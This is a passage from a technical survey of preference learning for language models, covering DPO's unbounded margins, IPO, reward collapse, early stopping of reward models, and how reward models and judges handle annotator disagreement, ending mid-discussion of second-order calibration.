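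Fisch and colleagues use a toy policy to show how training can make the winning answer less likely. The policy draws each word independently, ignoring word order. Suppose the winning answer is "I am moving out in June" and the losing one is "I am moving out in July". The shared words cancel, so training only makes "June" more likely and "July" less likely. As training continues, "June" becomes the most likely word at every position, and probability moves from the winning sentence to "June June June June June June". This happens faster when the two answers are similar. Stopping early enough to prevent it on similar pairs may leave the policy undertrained on pairs whose answers are very different.

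Real language models choose each word in context and share parameters across answers, so neither result applies to them exactly. Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumptions are closer to practice than they seem, because policies have far more parameters than there are labelled pairs. Other researchers have also observed the probability of preferred answers falling during DPO.

Their remedy brings back a separate reward model. They train one on the labels, then fit the policy so that its implied margins match the reward model's:

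$$\big(m_{\text{reward}}-m_{\text{policy}}\big)^2$$

For any two answers to a prompt, *m*_reward is the gap between the reward model's scores, and *m*_policy is the margin inside DPO's loss. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and here it trains the policy to match *m*_policy to *m*_reward. The targets are finite because the reward model's scores are finite, but they can still be extreme if the reward model has memorised its labels. Distillation thus moves the problem to the reward model, which is easier to regularise.

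A pessimistic version allows for uncertainty about which reward model is right by using a set of plausible ones. Its objective is to maximise the policy's improvement over the reference policy, as measured by whichever reward model in the set shows the least improvement. In practice, the policy is trained to match the reward model whose margins are closest to its own current margins. A further penalty grows without limit if the policy stops producing answers that the reference policy gives. Fisch and colleagues also added this penalty to ordinary DPO and show in a simplified analysis that the optimum is then finite.

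They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using 30,000 pairs relabelled by a reward model that served as the ground truth. They selected pairs to vary how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80%. When it won in at most half of the pairs, all the distillation methods achieved a higher true reward than DPO. The best method generally used a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the penalty to DPO without distillation gave no advantage over the distillation methods.

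On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, the differences were small. An AI judge preferred the ensemble-trained policy to the starting model 65.8% of the time, the single-model distillation policy 65.6% of the time, and the DPO policy 64.2% of the time. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble-trained policy won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. In this experiment, at least, DPO with a tuned β and a limited number of steps did not produce anything close to the degenerate policies that the theory permits.

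### Giving the margin a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to log-odds. They show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, both DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model maximise the average log-odds that people prefer the policy's answers. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to them as raising it from 50% to 91%. With few labels, the share that favours an answer can easily be 100% even when the true share is lower. If 80% of people prefer one answer, two labels will both favour it 64% of the time, and a single label always gives a share of 0% or 100%.

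Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. With β again as the weight of the penalty, the loss for each label is

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The log-ratio now has a target of 1/(2β), and the loss rises if the policy overshoots it. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that this keeps the policy near the reference, which DPO's loss doesn't do. Unlike in DPO, β determines where training ends. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, one label for A moves the policy to a 62:38 split when β is 1 and to 99.3:0.7 when β is 0.1.

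Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a bandit with three options, where each pair had one label and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO chose the top option every time, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. The paper contains no experiments with language models. It suggests that ordinary reward models have suffered less than DPO because developers regularise them in practice, which keeps their scores short of the infinite values that fit the labels best.

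A bounded margin can still be miscalibrated. IPO sets the same target for every label, whether the population splits 60:40 or 99:1. Even if pooling works perfectly, the log-ratio settles at (2*p* − 1)/(2β), which is linear in the population split, but it would have to equal the log-odds to match that split. With β = 0.25 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the policy reproduces a 60:40 split almost exactly but turns 90:10 into 83:17 and 99:1 into 88:12. No value of β reproduces all three splits.

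IPO also leaves the probability of unlabelled answers open. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, only two of which are compared in the data. The loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities, but the third answer can have any probability. Fisch and colleagues describe a case where the labels favour B over A and C over B. Adding a label for C over A should increase confidence that C is better than A, but under IPO it reduces the gap between them by a third, because the new label has the same target gap as the others.

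The result also depends on which answers the developer samples. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions on preferences, comparing highly ranked answers more often makes the IPO policy favour them more strongly. If developers repeatedly retrain the policy on comparisons between its own answers, it can oscillate or collapse to a few answers.

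### Reward collapse

A reward model can also learn misleading scores when every label is correct. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, consider a dataset with one ranking of several answers for each prompt. They restrict scores to between 0 and 1, which rules out infinite margins, and assume that the network is flexible enough to fit each prompt perfectly. Training then maximises

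$$\sum_{i<j}U(r_i-r_j)$$

for each prompt, where *r_i* is the score of the answer ranked *i*-th and *U* is an increasing function, such as the log of the logistic function in the usual loss. Nothing in this sum depends on the prompt except the order of the answers. The best list of scores is therefore the same for every prompt. Answers to "what is the capital of New Zealand", which are right or wrong, get the same spread of scores as a set of short stories whose quality varies gradually. If there are only two answers, the winner always scores 1 and the loser 0.

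The shape of the common distribution depends on *U*. For the usual logistic loss, Song and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers grows, at least 1/(κ + 1) of the answers score exactly 1 and an equal share score exactly 0, where κ is the slope of *U* at a margin of 0 divided by its slope at a margin of 1. Without rescaling, κ is 1.86, so at least 35% of answers score 1 and at least 35% score 0. If *U* is −1/*x* instead, the scores are spread evenly.

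Song and colleagues built a dataset of 8,192 questions with eight answers each and used each answer's length as its true reward. For questions marked open-ended, the lengths were spread fairly evenly between 10 and 80 words. For the other questions, they clustered around 30 and 60 words. Early in training, a small reward model gave the two kinds of question different distributions of scores. By the end of training, the distributions were nearly identical, both on the training questions and on 16 test questions.

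Song and colleagues prevented the collapse by making *U* depend on the prompt, with −1/*x* for open-ended questions and *x* for the rest. This prompt-aware training requires the developer to decide in advance which prompts are open-ended, so the spread of scores reflects the developer's judgement and not the annotators' preferences. Early stopping also avoids collapse, but Song and colleagues consider the stopping point somewhat arbitrary and warn that the model may miss other important features. Rankings from several people would also help, because where the rankings disagreed, the sum would contain conflicting comparisons and the best scores would no longer be the same for every prompt.

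### Large reward models and the one-epoch rule

All these results describe training that runs close to convergence, but developers usually stop after one epoch. During that epoch, the model makes each prediction before it has trained on the label. The updates therefore push its predictions towards the population's split in preferences, on average over the possible annotators, as in the proper-scoring argument. Memorising a label lowers the loss only if the same pair appears again. Stopping after one epoch gives weaker protection against extreme scores if answers recur within the epoch, as they did in InstructGPT's rankings, where one answer could appear in eight pairs.

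Recent reports mostly support stopping early. *Command A* (2025), from the Canadian AI company Cohere, reports that the company's reward models memorised so much that performance suffered a "catastrophic collapse" in a second epoch on the same data. Cohere therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then on about 350,000 better ones. In its best data, it labelled ties 0.5 and all other pairs 0.999. With a label of 0.999, the loss is lowest at a finite score margin, but that margin is 6.9, so the label does little to limit confidence.

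*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found a milder effect in reward models trained for three epochs on two preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. The models memorised every training example. Their accuracy peaked after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and ended slightly lower. Much longer runs did substantially worse on validation data. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers limited preference tuning of the policy to one epoch and still found early stopping important, so they treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

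*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides the main evidence that reward models can perform well after more than one epoch of training. It compares Bradley–Terry reward models trained with different base models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of epochs. Eight of the 18 best were trained for two epochs. Of the 17 reward models used to train policies, several that worked well had also been trained for more than one epoch. Larger reward models scored better, which the paper attributes to their stronger base models. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models of all three sizes overfitted within two epochs, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters.

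There is less direct evidence on how extreme large reward models' scores are. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that standard Bradley–Terry scores, passed through the logistic function, are often close to 0 or 1. But these are scores of single answers. Two answers with scores of 8 and 8.4 would both come out near 1, although their margin of 0.4 is almost exactly right for a 60:40 split.

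Accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model is overconfident, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Doubling every margin between scores would turn a 90% prediction into a 98.8% one and leave accuracy unchanged. A second epoch of training could therefore improve a model's accuracy while making it more overconfident.

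## Do trained reward models notice when people disagree?

Ordinary reward models are about as confident on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs where annotators agree. Measuring this requires datasets that keep several people's labels for each pair, and few exist. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Previously, only the merged labels were public.

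### How often annotators disagree, and why

MultiPref annotators chose the better answer or declared a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

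The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then assigned these causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns below don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
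| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous requests are a subtler cause. When a HelpSteer2 user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server and the other displayed a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as taste and how people read the request influence over 75% of disagreements. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's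 kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Confidence on disputed pairs

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained one on majority labels and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example. For about 500 held-out pairs per dataset, they recorded the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

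| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators see a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators disagree | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators strongly disagree | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The last row covers pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. Both MultiPref models were more confident on these pairs than on pairs where annotators agreed. The HelpSteer2 models were two to four percentage points less confident on disputed pairs.

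The margin between two answers should be zero both when people are indifferent and when they are evenly divided. The reward models' confidence fell by 8 to 12 points when most annotators found the answers equally good, but it did not reflect even divisions of opinion.

Training on all labels brought average confidence close to accuracy. On MultiPref, the majority-label model had a mean confidence of 76.2%, but the answer it scored higher matched individual annotators' labels only 66.3% of the time. For the all-labels model, the figures were 64.7% and 64.8%. However, that model gave agreed and disputed pairs the same confidence, even though no model can match every label on a pair where annotators chose different answers. Its confidence was probably too high on some pairs and too low on others, with the errors cancelling in the average. Ordinary calibration can hide such errors, and second-order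 calibration is meant to expose them.

### Why training on all labels doesn't single out disputes

Disputed pairs should have smaller margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen, strongly disputed pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. A perfect detector would score 1, and chance is 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on all labels scored 0.438 and 0.489. All four scores are slightly below chance, but with only about 70 strongly disputed pairs in each test set, the standard error is around 0.04, so the margins may carry no information about disputes.

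AUROC depends only on the order of the margins, so halving every margin leaves it unchanged. On MultiPref, the majority-label model's average confidence corresponds to a margin of 1.30 on agreed pairs and 1.37 on disputed ones. Training on every label roughly halved both, to 0.70 and 0.68. Fang and colleagues likewise reduced the overall size of the margins by training on vote shares, but this doesn't by itself show that a model can tell which pairs are disputed.

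To change the order, a model has to predict from the text which new pairs will divide people. The labels contain this information, since training pushes the margin towards zero on a pair that splits two against two and pushes it up on a unanimous pair. But these updates change parameters that all pairs share. If a model learns mainly that detailed answers win two thirds of all labels, it will give a detailed answer a 67% chance on every question, whether nearly everyone wants detail or half the users find it tiresome. This is the pooling of similar prompts described earlier, with pools too coarse to separate the two kinds of question.

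The margin may even be larger when people disagree strongly. People tend to have strong preferences when two answers differ a lot, as with the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces, and such differences also give a reward model more basis for a large margin. That would explain why confidence on MultiPref was highest for the strongly disputed pairs, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

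### Reward models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also trained distributional reward models. Their mean-variance model describes the score of each answer by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of A and B then has

$$\text{mean}=\mu_A-\mu_B,\qquad \text{variance}=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation ρ, used only in training, rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. The predicted share of ties is the probability that A's reward minus B's falls between −0.5 and 0.5. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference for A, and anything larger means a significant one. Training brings these predicted shares close to those in the annotators' actual labels.

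This lets the model distinguish pairs that people are indifferent between from pairs they disagree about. If the two means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% of people significantly preferring A and 23% significantly preferring B. A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a margin of zero.

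The researchers flagged a pair as disputed when |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B) was low, with λ tuned on 500 other pairs. This method's AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. The model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary reward models did. A second design, which predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 scores for each answer, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. It flags an answer when it predicts extreme scores (1s and 5s).

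These scores are better than chance, but the models are still weak detectors of disagreement. A score of 0.648 means the model ranks a disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one about 65% of the time. The models also need information that single-label data lack, namely labels from several annotators per pair and a record of ties or of how good each answer was. The earlier distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learns only from which answer won, scored 0.549 and 0.573 in the same tests, and its accuracy fell to 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. The later discussion of uncertainty covers other distributional designs and measures of calibration such as expected calibration error.

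### Language models as judges

Many developers evaluate chatbots with a language-model judge instead of a reward model. Zhang and colleagues used the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, which allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of disputed pairs and 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%. Like the reward models, the judge responded more to ties than to disputes.

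It also tended to favor compliance in disputed pairs. When one MultiPref answer complied with a borderline request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. For ambiguous requests from another dataset, a judge gave answers that covered several interpretations an average of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for answers that asked the user what they meant.

The researchers then used their HelpSteer2 model to search WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, for prompts likely to divide people, and read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, a chatbot had asked for clarification, and it lost in five. A chatbot deliberately made cautious in such cases loses points on the benchmark, even though many people would prefer the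 cautious answer.

### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Three to five labels per pair give only a rough idea of how a population splits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per pair. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real conversations, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto, and chose 15 distinct answers to each by clustering the answers of many language models. From 2,296 online annotators, they collected 25 ratings of each answer on a 1-to-5 scale (18,750 in total) and 25 comparisons for each of ten pairs of answers per prompt (12,500 in total).

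Jiang and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores of six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench. The average correlation between a reward model's scores and the mean human rating was 0.33 over all 750 answers. It was 0.29 among the 120 answers with the most varied ratings, 0.18 among the 60 most varied, and −0.07 among the 30 most varied. For pairs, the correlation of the best reward model on this task fell from 0.40 over all 500 pairs to 0.17 on the 325 most disputed. The correlation of the judge GPT-4o, when asked for an overall rating, fell from 0.24 to 0.03. They conclude that reward models and judges are less well calibrated where people disagree.

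The evidence is weaker than it looks. For the pairs, they measured disagreement as one minus the share of votes for the more popular answer, counting each tie as half a vote. If *n_A* and *n_B* people prefer each answer and *n* people vote in all, this equals

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{|n_A-n_B|}{2n}$$

The most disputed pairs are those where the vote is closest to even, so the average human preference is close to zero in all of them. Because these averages vary so little, the same amount of error in a scorer produces a lower correlation. A thermometer that is often two degrees off tracks the temperature much better over a year than over a week when it barely changes. Disputed single answers have a similar problem, because ratings spread from 1 to 5 tend to average out near the middle.

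The fall in correlation also depends on how one measures disagreement. Jiang and colleagues tried six measures for single answers and report consistent findings. But when they selected answers by the share of annotators who departed from the most common rating, the reward models' correlation rose from 0.33 for the full set to 0.36 for the top 120 and 0.38 for the top 30.

Like accuracy, correlation can't show overconfidence, because it doesn't change when all the scores are scaled up. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models assign widely different scores to answers that people rate equally highly, but the correlations don't measure the size of those differences. *Diverging Preferences* provides more direct evidence, but it uses far fewer labels per pair.

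### The dispute over homogeneous outputs

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that language models all give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted each answer to a vector, called an embedding, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. In the paper's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers formed two clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

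In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed three of the paper's claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, beginning with the two clusters. They found that 90% of 2,150 answers shared by the original researchers contained the river metaphor and only 3% the weaving one. The rest used many rarer metaphors. This contradicts the description of two clusters, but it doesn't suggest much variety.

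Their second objection is that using unrelated prompts as the comparison makes almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike. When they compared answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as a river and a thief as metaphors for time, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt answers in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody knows how this compares with the convergence among people's answers, because neither group of researchers has a usable sample of human responses.

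The third dispute is about remedies. Because one sampling method failed, Jiang and colleagues had concluded that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues show that rewording the prompt increases the spread of the embeddings, though it didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Jiang and colleagues now call such measures an important part of the solution.

The reply doesn't re-examine the 25 ratings per answer or the correlations with reward models. It confirms one of the original measurements, finding that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 across 15 mostly newer models. Neither paper traces the similarity to reward models, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from pretraining, alignment or contaminated data.

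### Adding estimated disagreement to training

If the training data have only one label per pair, a developer can try to estimate how much people disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) started from an existing reward model trained on four public datasets. For 150 test pairs, they asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On the 44 pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer, the model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80. On the 106 pairs where several answers could be correct, the correlation was 0.57 and the average error was 26 percentage points.

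They then asked Llama-3-70B, a larger language model, to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. If *k* of the *n* judgements favour the first answer, the target margin is

$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The new loss for a pair subtracts it from the score difference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

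The human label still decides which answer is the winner. When the two answers have equal scores, the gradient that increases the margin between them has a magnitude of 0.5 for an evenly split pair, as usual, and 0.73 for a unanimous pair. Unanimous pairs therefore have more influence on what the model learns.

Padmakumar and colleagues call this regularisation, but it doesn't cap the scores. For a pair with one label, there is still no finite score gap that minimises the loss, and a pair with an even split gets the ordinary loss. Even with perfect pooling, the loss would overstate the majority's share. If the human labels and the synthetic votes both favour one answer 90:10, *m* is 0.8 and the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 95%.

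Retraining with the new loss nevertheless raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers from 0.57 to 0.63 and cut the average error from 26 points to 23. Results on prompts with one correct answer barely changed. The largest gain was on PRISM, a dataset the model hadn't trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66. On WebGPT, one of the training datasets, the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.64. Each dataset contributed only 25 test pairs, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The target is also uncertain because it is based on three people's guesses about ten others, not a measured population split. The ten synthetic votes all come from a single machine judge, a weakness noted earlier.

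### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison forces annotators to choose even if they would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three machine-written answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with a short reason. The 107 prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and three participants judged each prompt. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

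The 79% figure is limited evidence of shared views. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. When all three participants had to accept an answer, Chua and colleagues found several such answers for 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% under random acceptance.

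The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the extra answers had merit. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. The study shows that people often accept an answer that a comparison would record as the loser, but it trained no reward model, so it can't show what one would learn from such judgements.

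### How much of the disagreement is error?

All of this matters less if annotators disagree mainly because they make mistakes, since a reward model would then be right to ignore the disagreement. Occasional mistakes could explain the reported rates of disagreement. If all four MultiPref annotators would choose the same answer on reflection, but each independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time, they would disagree on 40% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The observed rate is 39%.

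*Diverging Preferences* has no category for careless clicks in its list of causes, so it can't rule out that they explain some of the disagreements. Its error category covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may overlook or judge more or less harshly. Most pairs of answers differ in length or format, so someone who reads a pair afterwards will usually find a difference that could explain the disagreement, even if a careless click caused it.

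The distributional models provide better evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement. Random slips can't be predicted from the text, but these models picked out strongly disputed pairs more often than chance, so some of the disagreement must depend on what the answers say. That disagreement could still include mistakes, since annotators will miss more errors in a difficult technical answer than in a simple one.

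*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the judgements of trained annotators and members of the public on 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave consistent judgements on 70% of the pairs and opposite ones on only 4.5%, so most of the inconsistencies were not outright reversals. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two groups' labels. The groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six chatbots in the dataset identically. Random mistakes would average out in this way, as would differences of taste that don't favour any one chatbot.

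Asking the same person twice would separate the two explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that subtracting how often annotators contradict themselves from how often they disagree with each other measures lasting differences between people. On the flatmate prompt, which splits users 60:40, two randomly chosen users will disagree 48% of the time. If each user has a firm preference, nobody will contradict themselves, and the gap between the two rates is 48 points. If every user wavers and chooses the message 60% of the time, they will also contradict themselves 48% of the time, and the gap is zero.

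*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using such checks in training, by giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves and treating only consistent differences as real preferences. Most existing data can't support this. As *Whose Gold?* points out, HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, and in PRISM no two people ever rate the same item.

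## What do single labels leave undetermined?

One label per prompt doesn't show why people split over a pair of answers or how far the split on a particular prompt is from the model's prediction. Collecting more prompts with one label each wouldn't answer either question, because different populations would produce exactly the same data.

### Three populations behind the same 50:50 labels

If a million anonymous people each labeled the same pair of answers once and their labels split 50:50, the split could have several explanations. Everyone might be wavering, so that each person would pick A half the time if asked repeatedly. There might be two equal camps, one that always prefers A and one that always prefers B. Or nobody might have a preference, and people pick at random because the form requires a choice.

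*What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes such populations with three quantities. Count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. For a person *z*, let *m(z)* be the average of these values over all the occasions on which that person might judge the pair, and let *a(z)* be the chance that the person has no preference. Then, across the population,

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m(z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}[m(z)],\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[a(z)]$$

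The average preference μ shows which way people lean overall. Persistent disagreement, τ, measures how much the average preference varies from person to person. The non-binary mass α is the share of judgements in which people don't strictly prefer either answer. If people without a preference choose by a fair coin flip, answer A receives a share (1 + μ)/2 of the labels, whatever τ and α are.

| Population | μ | τ | α | Same person agrees when asked twice | Declines to choose, if allowed |
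|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer could reasonably respond to each of these populations differently, by averaging out the wavering, personalising answers for the two camps, and asking the indifferent annotators a more informative question. But the paper proves that no test based on anonymous choices can tell any two of these populations apart. Any such test's error rates on the two add up to at least 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

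The labels do set some limits on τ and α:

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

Someone who has no preference on a share *a* of occasions can favour one answer on at most the remaining 1 − *a*, so |*m*| is at most 1 − *a*. Averaging over people gives the limit on α. Because *m* lies between −1 and 1, *m*² is never larger than |*m*|, so the average of *m*² is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from that average gives τ, so τ is at most 1 − α − μ². The paper shows that every combination within these limits can occur.

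For the flatmate prompt, μ is 0.2, so α can be anything from 0 to 0.8. If α is 0, 60% of users may firmly want the ready-to-send message and 40% the advice. If α is 0.8, then 20% want the message, nobody wants the advice, and 80% don't mind. Half of that 80% pick the message by chance, which brings its share of the labels to 60%. A chatbot that always sent the message would disappoint 40% of users in the first population and nobody in the second. On a prompt that splits 99:1, α can't exceed 0.02 and τ can't exceed 0.04, which leaves much less room for ambiguity.

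Assuming that indifferent users choose by a fair coin flip is optimistic. Suppose 20% of users want A, 40% want B, and 40% have no preference but always click on the longer answer, which is A. A then receives 60% of the labels, although users with a preference favour B by two to one. If the developer doesn't know how indifferent users choose, even μ is uncertain. Showing the answers in random order cancels out a habit of clicking on the left, but not a habit of picking the longer answer.

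### Asking again, and letting people decline to choose

Asking the same person twice reveals τ. Write the two labels as *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, each +1 or −1. For any one person they are independent and each averages *m(z)*, so their product averages *m(z)*². Across the population, the product therefore averages μ² + τ, and subtracting μ² leaves

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]-\mu^2=\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)$$

Wavering is independent from one occasion to the next, so only a lasting difference between people can make the two labels covary.

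The same calculation explains why developers can subtract one disagreement rate from another. Two labels of this kind differ with a probability of half of one minus their average product. That product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person asked twice, so

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the flatmate example with firm preferences, the gap of 48 percentage points corresponds to a τ of 0.96, the largest value a 60:40 split allows.

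Researchers seldom collect such repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about their users, is an exception. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first called one response slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the inconsistencies may not be reversals. If they all were, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time. Two different people who must choose between two answers disagree at most 50% of the time on average, so τ could average no more than 0.36 in these comparisons, and lasting differences between people would explain at most 36% of the disagreement. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a slight preference is a poor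 guide to what the same person will choose next time.

The proof assumes that the second label doesn't depend on the first. Annotators who remember their first choice and repeat it will seem more settled than they are, which inflates τ.

Repeating a question can't distinguish wavering from indifference, because people in both populations agree with themselves half the time. Adding a "no preference" button solves this, since the share of people who press it is α. The share who choose A minus the share who choose B is μ. But the button alone can't distinguish wavering people from fixed camps, so a developer needs both the button and repeated questions to determine α, μ and τ. Even then, the button groups people who find the answers equally good with people who can't compare them, unless the form offers separate options. A high τ shows that people differ in a lasting way, but they may differ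 in how they read the instructions rather than in their values.

The evidence for all this is mathematical. The experiments in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* use only simulated annotators, generated from the constructions in its proofs, and train no reward model. In one experiment, a rule sorted 360 simulated prompts by whether they mostly involved wavering, lasting disagreement or indifference. The three groups had the same vote shares. Given 512 anonymous labels per prompt and nothing else, the rule sorted a third of the prompts correctly, no better than chance. Adding repeats identified the lasting disagreement, and adding abstentions identified the indifference, but recovering all three groups required both. These results confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about real annotators. They also apply to pairs that many people have labelled, whereas single-label data have only one label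 per prompt.

### Calibrated, yet wrong about every prompt

With one label per pair, a model has to pool prompts, and pooling can hide large errors on individual prompts. For example, the calibrated model described earlier predicts 60% for every prompt when half the prompts split 90:10 and the other half 30:70.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, make this precise. Let Φ(*x*) stand for everything about a prompt *x* that affects the model's output. Two prompts with the same Φ are indistinguishable to the model. Ordinary, or first-order, calibration requires each prediction to equal the average true split among the prompts that the model can't tell apart:

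$$\hat p(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(X)\mid \Phi(X)=\Phi(x)\big]$$

Second-order calibration also requires the model to report the variance of the true splits within that group:

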